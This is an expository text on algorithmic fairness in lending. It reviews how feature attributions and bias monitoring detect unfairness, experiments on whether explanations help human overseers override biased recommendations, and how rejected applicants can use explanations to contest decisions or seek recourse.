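Developers can also use the gap decomposition on a deployed model. If the model and baseline stay the same, the change in the gap from one month to the next equals the sum of the changes in each feature's contribution. Suppose that in the original postcode model the share of group B with a postcode indicator of 1 falls from 20% to 10%. The gap then rises from 0.30 to 0.35, and postcode accounts for the entire increase.

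Ghosh and colleagues built a monitoring system on this principle. They simulated a model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, they introduced an error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having a lower degree. The average gap between women's and men's predicted salaries went from $156 to −$8,677, and the attributions assigned most of the gap to education. When they removed the error on the third day, the gap returned to normal. The salary formula and the share of postgraduates given in the paper imply a loss of about $4,000, so the size of the change is puzzling, but the system still identified the right feature.

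A common outcome statistic performed worse in this test. The ratio of women's to men's chances of exceeding a salary cut-off was 0.99 for $50,000 and 0.85 for $100,000, above the usual warning threshold of 0.8. It fell below that threshold only at $200,000, where it was 0.66. Comparing the groups' average predictions would have revealed the problem without attributions, which were needed only to find the cause.

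It may take a lender months or years to learn who defaults, so it has a particular reason to monitor scores, which are available immediately. But scores cannot show whether error rates have changed. In an experiment reported in *FMMO* (2026), the gap in false positive rates between age groups widened by over 6% after the data shifted, while overall accuracy fell only slightly. Age was not among the five most important features in the SHAP results before or after the shift, so someone who checked only whether those results were stable would have missed the change. *FMMO* recommends monitoring performance separately for each group.

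Such monitoring needs no explanations. One established technique, CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which a gap exceeds a tolerated level and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and dataset after an attempt to make each model fairer. The alarm flagged nine within two steps of deployment because that attempt had left their gaps at 0.1 or more. It flagged another five at seven to eight steps into a simulated shift, and never flagged the other seven. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so the counts show how the alarm behaves but do not predict how often real models become unfair. *KAISEN* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor groups of patients in clinical models, and reports how quickly it detects a change and how often it raises a false alarm.

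If the lender retrains its model, a growing gap may come from changes in the data or in what the model has learned. Suppose the groups' difference in postcodes grows from 0.6 to 0.7 while the weight on postcode rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The gap increases from 0.30 to 0.42, and each change causes about half of the increase. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tries to separate the two causes by retraining a credit model every year and comparing its fairness metrics and SHAP values by group over time.

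Sometimes the cause of unfairness is outside the model. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studied a property valuation system over three deployments. Between updates, the valuations stayed fixed while prices rose faster in some parts of the market than in others, so the pattern of over- and undervaluation changed. Relative price movements alone were enough to predict the direction of the change. Attributions for the fixed valuations would have stayed the same, so developers would have had to look at market prices to find the cause.

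## Do explanations help decision-makers decide more fairly?

A loan officer sees one application at a time, with the model's recommendation, and must follow or override it. Unlike the model's developers, she cannot retrain it. Many people nevertheless expect such officers to catch unfair outputs, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under that Act, identifies three hopes behind the requirement: that people will correct a system's biases and errors, answer for its decisions, and take account of individual circumstances. Explanations could help most with correcting biases and errors.

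The idea is that an explanation shows the officer why the model recommends a rejection, she judges whether the reason is a good one, and she overrides the recommendation if it is not. Four things have to go right for this to make lending fairer:

1. *The explanation reveals the reason.* When postcode is a proxy for group B, a SHAP chart shows only the postcode.
2. *The officer recognises a bad reason.* She may not know who lives in that postcode. She may also object to a feature that does no harm, since a model that uses group membership can be fairer than one that ignores it.
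3. *She overrides the recommendation.* She may be short of time, or trust the software more than herself. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on automated advice *automation bias*. It is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out.
4. *The override corrects a mistake.* A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. An applicant whose postcode lowered her score may also have more debt than she can repay, in which case the officer approves a loan that will go bad.

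### Overriding more and overriding better

An officer who overrides more recommendations may be better at spotting faulty ones, or she may simply be more suspicious. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two possibilities by treating oversight as *signal detection*, a framework psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The signal here is an inaccurate or unfair output. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones, and *response bias* is how readily she treats any output as faulty.

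The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides and F is the share of right recommendations that she overrides. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 100 borderline applicants, 30 of whom would repay:

| | Wrong rejections overridden (of 30) | Right rejections overridden (of 70) | Sensitivity (d′) |
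| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 15 | 14 | 0.84 |
| An explanation that makes her suspicious | 21 | 26 | 0.85 |
| An explanation that helps her find mistakes | 21 | 14 | 1.37 |

With an explanation, the suspicious officer approves six more reliable payers than she would without one, but also twelve more people who will default. Her sensitivity has hardly changed. If a study counted only the wrong rejections she overrides, both explanations would score equally well.

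*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, which can succeed only if people are able to detect the relevant cues. Poor attention, motivation or training can each prevent this detection. An explanation supplies extra cues, which are useful only if they tend to accompany faulty outputs. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), attempts to improve oversight by training people or showing them the system's confidence have had inconsistent results. The paper also notes the irony that organisations often introduce AI because they want better decisions than people make, then ask the same people to check it.

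### Highlighted words in biographies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people override an AI's recommendations when they should. They asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. All participants saw the same AI recommendations and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

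One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as "husband", "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from applying LIME to two real models that used different vocabularies but gave the same recommendation for all 14 biographies. The recommendation was wrong for three women who were professors and three men who were teachers. Earlier research had found that occupation models tend to make gender-stereotyped errors like these.

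Explanations did not make people more accurate. The group without explanations got 59.5% of the biographies right, compared with 56.9% for the group whose explanations used job-related words and 58.0% for the group whose explanations used gendered words. These differences were not statistically significant. Following every recommendation would have given 57% accuracy, so people's own judgment added little in any group.

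The explanations changed participants' opinions and decisions. Participants rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5 when they saw gendered words and 3.5 when they saw job-related words. Across both groups, those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it most fair. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that gendered words made an override 4.5 percentage points more likely than job-related words did. But participants overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, and the ratio of good overrides to bad ones was no better than without explanations.

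Explanations based on gendered words still made decisions fairer by at least one measure. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men, a gap of 19.3 points. Explanations based on gendered words halved this gap to 9.7 points, while those based on job-related words widened it. The gap for the opposite mistake, taking teachers for professors, followed the same pattern.

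The gap halved because people who saw gendered words became more willing to call any woman a professor, whether or not she was one. They also seem to have mistaken more male professors for teachers, although the evidence for this is weaker. Women professors did benefit, but this depended on the AI making the kind of errors people suspected. If the AI had wrongly labelled women as professors, the same suspicion would probably have made matters worse.

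The result for job-related words matters more for lenders, because a lender that leaves sex and ethnicity out of its model will produce explanations that list legitimate-looking features such as income and debt. In the experiment, explanations that highlighted job-related words led people to accept more of the stereotyped recommendations, although the recommendations were the same. A deployer could exploit this by choosing which features its staff see.

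### Loan decisions with visible and hidden bias

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when bias comes through a proxy. They analysed the decisions of 350 people in the United States, each of whom judged 20 loan applications in two rounds of ten. The applications came from the lending site Prosper. The researchers gave each applicant an invented gender, assigned so that men repaid on time more often, and trained models on these records. In every round, the AI predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

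For 119 participants, the model used the applicant's gender directly, and the application showed it. For the other 231, the model and the application included the applicant's university instead of gender, and attending a women's college counted against the applicant. In both groups, some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had influenced the prediction.

After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the usual threshold of 80%. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges mainly women attend. The researchers measured fairness by dividing each participant's approval rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means demographic parity. The table shows the changes, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

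| Change | Women's approval rate, gender version | Women's approval rate, university version | Ratio, gender version | Ratio, university version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the chart | −13 points* | −7 points* | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without the chart | +6 points | +3 points | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias, with the chart | +8 points* | +7 points* | +0.09 | +0.10* |
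| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, without the chart | – | +8 points | – | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, with the chart | – | +10 points* | – | +0.16* |

The chart made decisions less fair in both versions, though for different reasons. When it showed gender, people noticed the problem: they rated the model 0.89 points less fair on a five-point scale and were 33 percentage points more likely to cite unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. Yet they approved fewer women than people who had no chart. When the chart showed the university, fairness ratings did not change significantly, which suggests that most people had not recognised it as a proxy for gender.

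Participants' written reasons help to explain this. Some who had the chart remarked that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, apparently taking that opinion from the model. One person recognised Bryn Mawr as a women's college but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Another, who already knew about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI more at the outset were less likely to notice the hidden bias, and in the chart comparisons, those with greater trust tended to make less fair decisions in both versions.

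The chart also raised accuracy, by about 4 percentage points in the gender version and 2 in the university version. This is not very reassuring, because the researchers had built the difference between men and women into the outcomes, so anyone who followed the bias scored higher. Under this design, approving more women to reach demographic parity also means approving more late payers.

Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's own predictions in every condition, but adding the chart took away part of the benefit of having a person involved. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids in the rental housing market. Explanations made those decisions less fair too, even after participants stopped seeing the AI's predictions and explanations.

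### Does telling people about the bias help?

Disclosure had its clearest effect on people who also had the chart. In the university version, learning about the bias and the colleges led them to approve 10 points more women, and their ratio rose by 0.16. They could now see why a women's college had a negative bar, and some used this as a reason to override the model.

Disclosure mostly offset the chart's harm to fairness, but people who had both made no fairer decisions than people who had neither. The ratios differed by 0.01 in the gender version and by 0.03 in the university version, and neither difference was significant.

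The evidence that disclosure fails without a chart is weak. In the gender version, the ratio rose by 0.09 both with and without the chart, and the groups without one had only 45 to 51 people each. No group did the second round without a disclosure, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the questions about the model's fairness that everyone answered between rounds.

A lender that relied on disclosure would face a further problem. Its model rejects 70 of the 100 applicants in group B, including 16 who would have repaid. An officer who knows only that the model rejects too many reliable payers in this group cannot tell which applicants they are. If she overrides rejections at random, she will on average approve more than three future defaulters for every reliable payer. In signal detection terms, the disclosure changes how readily she approves applicants (her response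 bias) but not how well she distinguishes reliable payers from defaulters (her sensitivity).

Where the law allows it, developers could make the same correction by lowering the cut-off for the whole group, which would be more consistent than relying on a dozen officers to act on a warning. Goyal and colleagues agree that correcting a known bias in the model would be better. They recommend disclosure for organisations that cannot do this, for example because they only have access to the outputs of another company's model.

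### Why the first two experiments disagree

When the explanation showed gender, people overrode more recommendations in the biography experiment but agreed more with the model in the loan experiment. One likely reason is that the gendered highlights gave hardly any legitimate basis for a recommendation, while the loan chart showed gender beside the size of the loan, the applicant's job and other ordinary features. One participant disregarded gender but still rejected a woman because the other negative features pointed to late payment.

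Most real explanations would resemble the loan chart, and Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a real model might highlight a mix of sensitive and relevant features. The halved gap in their experiment may therefore be harder to reproduce in practice than the increased agreement with a biased model.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the right answer, when its explanation relied on a feature they thought irrelevant or misleading, or when they recognised the kind of case that an AI tends to get wrong.

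All three routes require people to already know something about the subject. A feature attribution shows how the model uses a feature, but the reader has to know how that feature relates to the outcome in reality. Few people have a firm view of how a person's college affects loan repayment, which may be why participants in the loan experiment accepted the relationship the model used.

In Chen and colleagues' study, feature attributions did not improve decisions, and they increased *overreliance*, or following the AI when it is wrong. Studies that the paper reviews suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that conveyed nothing about the AI inspired about as much trust as real ones.

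Goyal et al. and Schoeffer et al. studied laypeople, who may have weaker views about a task than a loan officer with years of experience. Chen et al. cite research in which less experienced child welfare workers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff tended to investigate further. Experience might therefore reduce overreliance among loan officers too, but it would not necessarily make their decisions fairer, since an officer's strong views can include prejudices.

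### A chart of the AI's bias in parole cases

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more encouraging result. They asked 48 laypeople in the United States, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, to grant or deny parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice plus a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which ethnic group, and how much each feature contributed.

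The cases came from US records of defendants with COMPAS scores. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so the groups did not differ in their records. They simulated both the advice, which was right exactly half the time, and the charts, in which the bias shown was randomly generated.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of Black and white candidates who were denied parole. They ignored the direction of this difference and averaged its size over all participants:

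| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial gap in denials | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Expected gap from coin flips | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Average gap by sex in denials | 22.9 points | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |

The racial gap nearly halved, and accuracy stayed about the same. But the number of decisions doubled from each condition to the next, and a gap based on few decisions is more likely to be large by chance. Someone who flips a coin for four Black and four white candidates may easily deny parole to three of one group and one of the other. These chance gaps don't cancel out in the average when researchers ignore which group each gap favors.

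The row for coin flips comes from a calculation that is not in the paper. If a participant makes n decisions, half of them about each group, and flips a fair coin each time, the expected size of the gap is

C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of n cases. For eight decisions this gives 70/256, or 27.3%. The results for 16 and 32 decisions are 19.6% and 14.0%. All three are within a point of the gaps that Daish and colleagues observed. The participants were not really flipping coins, as they were right about 60% of the time. But people with that accuracy and no racial bias would still show an average gap of about 26.7 points over eight decisions.

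Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the study. They found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. The paper gives no figures from the simulation, and this result is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because a fall from 27.3 to 14.0 points would usually be statistically significant with 48 participants. The racial gaps are therefore not good evidence that either the advice or the chart made people fairer.

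The paper's other main improvement may have a similar cause. Among candidates denied parole, the average share who had gone on to reoffend rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the chart. But half of all the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time must together deny parole to more reoffenders than non-reoffenders. The average can be as low as 45% only because it gives each participant equal weight, including those who denied parole to very few people. Each participant made eight decisions, so one mistake can greatly change the figure for someone who denied parole so rarely.

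Other results also suggest that the chart changed little. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a significant difference. Their rating of the system's usability fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. The charts contained random information, so it is unclear how they could have helped anyone judge a particular case, and Daish and colleagues say they do not know why decisions became fairer. An experiment with the same number of decisions in every condition could show whether the effect is real.

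### Past cases, evidence for each outcome and known faults

An explanation could instead help the officer form her own view of the applicant. Chen and colleagues tested one way of doing this by showing participants two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true outcome. These examples reduced overreliance, and people who used them did better than either people or the AI alone. They could reason from the outcomes of comparable cases and see when the AI had been wrong about one.

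The study was small and measured accuracy, not fairness. Most participants were highly educated and had experience with machine learning. The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples were less helpful than feature attributions. At the lender, showing similar past cases could repeat old mistakes. Because of the error with temporary contracts, the past borrowers who look most like an applicant may be people with truly unstable work. The examples might also be limited to applicants the lender approved, since it has no outcomes for the rest.

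Miller's evaluative AI is meant to keep people from using an explanation to justify the prediction that came with it, as they seem to have done with the chart in the loan experiment. It shows a loan officer reasons for both approval and rejection but no recommendation, so she has nothing to defer to. The evidence can still be biased. If a model penalises women's colleges, attending one will appear among the reasons to reject an applicant. None of the experiments described here tested this approach.

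Schoeffer and colleagues suggest helping decision-makers understand what information the AI has and lacks. The lender, for example, could tell officers that the model counts renewed contracts as new jobs. This warning is more useful than a general disclosure of bias against group B because it identifies the cases an officer should check. She can ask an applicant with several short contracts whether the work was continuous, and override the rejection if it was.

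The lender could test this by randomly assigning officers to receive the specific warning, the general disclosure or neither, and giving each officer the same number of past applications with known outcomes. For each group of applicants, it would compare how often the officers override wrong and right recommendations. If the specific warning works as intended, officers who receive it will approve more of the group B applicants who repaid, without approving more applicants who defaulted.

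## What can people affected by a decision do with an explanation?

A rejected loan applicant usually gets an explanation after the decision, and she cannot retrain the model as a developer could or override it as a loan officer could. She can use the explanation to judge whether the lender treated her fairly, to contest the rejection, or to get a better result next time. Each use needs different information. If the lender tells her that it turned her down mainly because of her income, she may accept that as a sensible reason. To contest the rejection, she would also need to know whether the lender recorded her income correctly, and to get a better result next time, she would need to know how much more income is required.

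### Early experiments on judging fairness

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote short cases in which a computer system made an unwelcome decision, such as refusing someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. They used four kinds of explanation: how strongly each feature counted, what changes would have altered the result, what happened to the most similar past customer, and how people of the same age, sex or occupation had fared. Nineteen people discussed the cases in a laboratory. Online, 325 people rated cases with one kind of explanation or none, and another 65 saw all four kinds for the same person.

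The kind of explanation made little difference to fairness ratings among people who saw only one. People who could compare explanations gave lower fairness ratings to the one about a similar customer than to the one about possible changes. An applicant rarely gets four explanations of one rejection, so the result from people who saw only one is probably the better guide to practice, although someone who applies to several lenders may be able to compare.

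In the laboratory, some participants were more willing to accept a rejection that came with a realistic alternative, such as asking for a smaller loan. One dismissed group statistics as impossible to act on. Another complained that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation".

Binns and colleagues had invented their explanations, so they could not test whether people notice when a model is unfair. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used a real model, trained on COMPAS records with race as a feature. For a few defendants, changing only their race would have changed the prediction. Each of 160 people in the United States judged six defendants, including two from this group, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction.

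Participants rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others. The difference was larger when the explanation covered the individual case than when it covered the whole model, though only some of these comparisons were statistically significant. The most revealing explanation stated that the defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white.

That statement lowered ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. A third of the participants considered it fair or had no strong view, and they rated the original model no lower than a version that gave race almost no weight. The same explanation can therefore lead two people to opposite judgements. The experiment also tested an easy case, because the model used race directly rather than through a proxy.

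In both studies, participants judged decisions about strangers. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the 71 participants had a small stake of their own. Working in 23 groups, they used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person entered how much they wanted each item. Participants rated the division three times: when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after a chance to change it together. The explanation gave the algorithm's rules and a table of everyone's preferences and shares.

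The rules alone did not persuade people that the division was fair. After seeing the table, some people rated the division as fairer because they learned that everyone had received about equal value, while others rated it as less fair because they learned that somebody had done badly. The division seemed fairer to all the groups when they had the chance to change it, although only 22% of them changed anything. Every group went through the steps in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from members talking to one another.

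Twelve participants also blamed any unfairness on the people who had entered the preferences, and no longer held the algorithm responsible. An explanation that lists a loan applicant's own choices, such as her debts, could similarly shift blame from the lender to her.

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, studied how much information people want. They showed 397 people cases of rejected loan applicants and varied what the lender disclosed. Participants rated informational fairness and the system's trustworthiness from 1 to 5:

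| Information given | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasons | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| The features used and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| The same, plus a ranking of the features | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| The same, plus three counterfactual explanations | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Counterfactual explanations made the information seem more adequate, but their effect on perceived trustworthiness was not statistically significant. The researchers did not measure how fair the model was. The ranking showed that the model used gender, as the least important of 11 features, and people who saw it still trusted the system more than people who saw no reasons. A lender with an unfair model could probably get similar ratings by disclosing the same amount.

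### Why a good result looks fair

An applicant also knows whether the decision went her way. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how much this matters with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers read about an algorithm for awarding a qualification that gives access to better-paid work. Some saw similar error rates for all groups, while others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each worker then received a randomly assigned pass or fail, rated the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7, and only afterwards learned that the result was random.

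Failing lowered the rating by about 1.0 point, while biased error rates lowered it by 0.4. Based on these figures, the average rating among workers who had expected to pass would be about 4.5 for a biased algorithm that passed them and 3.9 for an unbiased one that failed them.

This is somewhat reasonable, since someone who knows that she does good work has grounds to suspect an algorithm that fails her. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, so self-interest probably plays a part. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to justify unequal divisions that benefited them. People also experience their own results directly, whereas a table of error rates is about strangers.

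Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should help people judge fairness appropriately, not just lead them to give higher ratings. Suppose applicants rate a fair lender 4.0 and an unfair one 3.8. An explanation that raises both ratings by a point makes both lenders look better but doesn't help applicants tell them apart. An explanation that lowers the unfair lender's rating to 2.5 and leaves the fair lender's at 4.0 does help.

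Wang and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. Some workers read that the organisation published details of the algorithm, including its features and accuracy. They did not rate the algorithm as fairer overall, but biased error rates lowered their ratings by about half a point more than those of other workers. The experiment by Dodge and colleagues also compared fairer and less fair predictions, which makes it more informative than studies that measure only whether ratings rise.

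A loan applicant who knows only her own case has little evidence about whether the lender treats her group fairly. To judge that, she needs error rates for her group and the group it is compared with, which no explanation of a single rejection contains.

### People's own standards of fairness

A person affected by a decision also needs a standard to judge it by, and people choose different ones. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to set their own fairness criteria for a model that rates credit. Participants first described fairness in their own words, then used an interactive tool, with a researcher's help, to make those descriptions measurable.

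The participants produced 47 criteria. Twelve set criteria for the process and fourteen for the outcomes, with eight doing both. More than half of the process criteria banned certain features from the model, such as gender, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant had a telephone. Others limited a feature's weight or required credit history to count for more than anything else. For the outcomes, one participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as other people with good credit.

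These people could check their process criteria against a list of features and their weights. To check their outcome criteria, they would need the lender to report results by group, including groups it might never have thought to compare, such as unskilled workers. Banning a feature might not achieve what the participant wanted, because other features can act as proxies for it. The sample was small, and the tool may have influenced the answers by offering eight standard metrics and ready-made rules about features.

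In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people also looked far beyond legally protected features, and they accepted smaller gaps between groups than experts usually do.

In other circumstances people may prefer to keep a gap. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, mostly with some technical background, about an imaginary system for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on data from Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on data from Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three systems for both groups: one with 88% accuracy for everyone, one with 83% for everyone, and one that kept 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

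When the groups' separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal treatment. When their accuracy differed, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. This preference was not statistically significant when the group with the more accurate model also had more training data, perhaps because participants then attributed the difference to the data.

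Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept gaps that arise from real differences between groups, such as different base rates. The evidence is indirect, because participants saw accuracy figures but never base rates. Participants also tended to prefer 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B over 88% for both, which is strange because equal accuracy would have helped Race B without reducing accuracy for Race A. They may have doubted that such a system was possible, or treated the original figures as the natural starting point. None of the participants was a patient in the group with worse detection.

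The result suggests a risk in telling applicants about base rates. If the lender disclosed that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, people might accept its unequal approval rates without asking why repayment differs. The lender would also need to explain the likely causes, such as discrimination by employers.

### Why a lender might owe her an explanation

Experiments can show whether people like explanations, but a lender might owe an applicant an explanation even if she would dislike it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to use her knowledge of how an institution works to look after her own interests when dealing with it.

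Vredenburgh's argument starts from the power that institutions such as banks, employers and courts have over important parts of people's lives. People often cannot avoid dealing with these institutions, so they have a strong interest in being able to speak up for themselves. Before a decision, a loan applicant needs to know the lender's rules so that she can plan. Afterwards, she needs to know how the lender applied them so that she can point out a mistake or hold someone responsible. If the lender keeps its rules secret, she can do neither. Vredenburgh concludes that the applicant has a claim to know how the rules led to the decision and why the lender considers them justified.

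Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations can help people understand how the rules led to a decision, but neither gives a justification. If a lender tells an applicant by letter that her postcode lowered her score by 8 points, she still does not know why the lender thinks it is acceptable to judge her by where she lives.

Few applicants can assess a credit model, and a regulator can compare error rates more easily than any applicant can. One could argue that a regulator would therefore protect applicants better, but an applicant is better placed to find an error in her own record, such as the lender's mistake with temporary contracts.

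A more difficult objection is that a model the lender can explain may be less accurate. If it rejects more applicants who would repay, some of them would be better off with the opaque model. This matters less when the loss of accuracy is small, as it was for the two-rule model in the FICO contest. Many applicants might accept that loss in return for reasons they can check.

### Contesting a decision

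Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result. A counterfactual is most useful for contesting a loan decision when it concerns a fact the lender got wrong. Suppose an applicant learns that she would have got the loan with four years in her current job instead of the four months on record. If she has worked there for six years, she knows that the lender made an error and that the error is probably why she was refused.

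A counterfactual can also be evidence of discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race would change the result, the decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race does not show that race was irrelevant. Even if an explanation mentions only income, changing the applicant's race might also have altered the result.

An applicant may have other grounds for complaint, and the model's reasons are rarely enough to support them:

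| Complaint | Example | What she needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lender's data are wrong | It counted each renewed contract as a new job | A copy of her record and a way to correct it |
| The lender should not use this feature | Her postcode lowered her score | The list of features and the lender's reason for each |
| The lender treats her group worse | It rejects more reliable payers in group B | Error rates by group, which no single applicant can collect |
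| The lender ignored her circumstances | She missed payments while in hospital | A person who may take this into account |

In every case she needs to know whom to contact, how long she has to complain, and what happens if the lender refuses to change its decision. The person who reviews her complaint must have the power to change the decision, and must work from the original explanation, because a new one might differ if the lender has since retrained the model. Laws in the EU and elsewhere require some of this.

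Lee and colleagues treat an appeal as a form of *outcome control*, the ability to correct or change a result after the decision. Outcome control is what made the division of snacks seem fairer. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) tested the idea on loan decisions with 267 people. Explanations improved their ratings of the information, and a way to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. The study found no effect from human oversight.

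*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The difference shrank when the parties got a hearing and when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret.

All these experiments measured perceptions, and even an appeal that never succeeds might make a procedure look fairer. A lender should therefore count how many wrong rejections its appeals correct in each group. Suppose it rejects 12 reliable payers in group A and 16 in group B, and every reliable payer who appeals gets the loan. If half of those rejected in group A appeal but only a quarter in group B, the lender approves six more people in A and four more in B. The true positive rate rises from 80% to 90% in A and from 60% to 70% in B, so ten people benefit but the gap stays at 20 points. If half had appealed in group B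 too, the gap would have fallen to 10 points.

People with less time, money or confidence may be less likely to complain, so an individual right to contest decisions does not replace the need for developers to look for faults in the system and correct them for everyone.

### Getting a better decision next time

If the lender made no mistake, the applicant's best option may be to change her circumstances and apply again. Finding the easiest sufficient change is an optimisation problem:

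minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t and x′ ∈ A(x)

Here x is her current set of features and x′ is a changed set. The function f gives the model's score, t is the cut-off for approval, and c measures how difficult the change is. A(x) contains only changes she can make, such as paying off a debt or asking for a smaller loan. It excludes becoming younger or undoing a late payment. Without this restriction, the smallest change that leads to approval might be one she cannot make, such as being ten years older.

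The choice of c matters as much as the restriction. Wachter and colleagues define c as the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This makes years and euros comparable, but it treats an extra euro of income as equally hard for everyone to gain.

Consider two applicants who both score 65 when the cut-off is 70. One earns 20,000 euros a year. The other earns 50,000 but has larger debts. Each extra 1,000 euros of income adds one point, so both need 5,000 more:

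| | Earns €20,000 | Earns €50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra income needed | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Share of current income | 25% | 10% |
| Extra hours per week at the same hourly pay, starting from 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Annual pay rises of 3% needed | 8 | 4 |

Both applicants are the same number of euros short of approval, but as a share of income the poorer applicant's gap is two and a half times as large. The percentage is probably the better measure for people who would have to work longer or wait for a pay rise, though not always, because the better-paid applicant may already have reached the top of her pay scale.

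The calculation also assumes that one feature can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the poorer applicant finds a job that pays 25,000 euros. She gains 5 points for income but loses 4 because her time in the current job falls to zero. Her score is now 66, and the lender rejects her again even though she followed its explanation. To avoid this, the lender would need to know how a change in one feature affects the others.

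The advice may also no longer work if the lender retrains its model or raises the cut-off before she improves her score and reapplies. The lender could promise to honour the advice for a fixed period, though it would bear the risk if economic conditions worsened. None of the experiments described above followed rejected applicants to see whether an explanation helped them get a loan later, so the practical benefit remains largely unproven.

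### When one group has further to go

Recourse can differ between groups even when their approval rates are the same. Suppose a lender approves half of each group, but rejected applicants fall short of the cut-off by an average of 4 points in group A and 12 points in group B. If each extra 1,000 euros of income adds one point, they would need on average 4,000 euros more in group A and 12,000 euros more in group B. Demographic parity holds, but a rejected applicant in group A may be approved next year, while one in group B may have no realistic prospect of approval.

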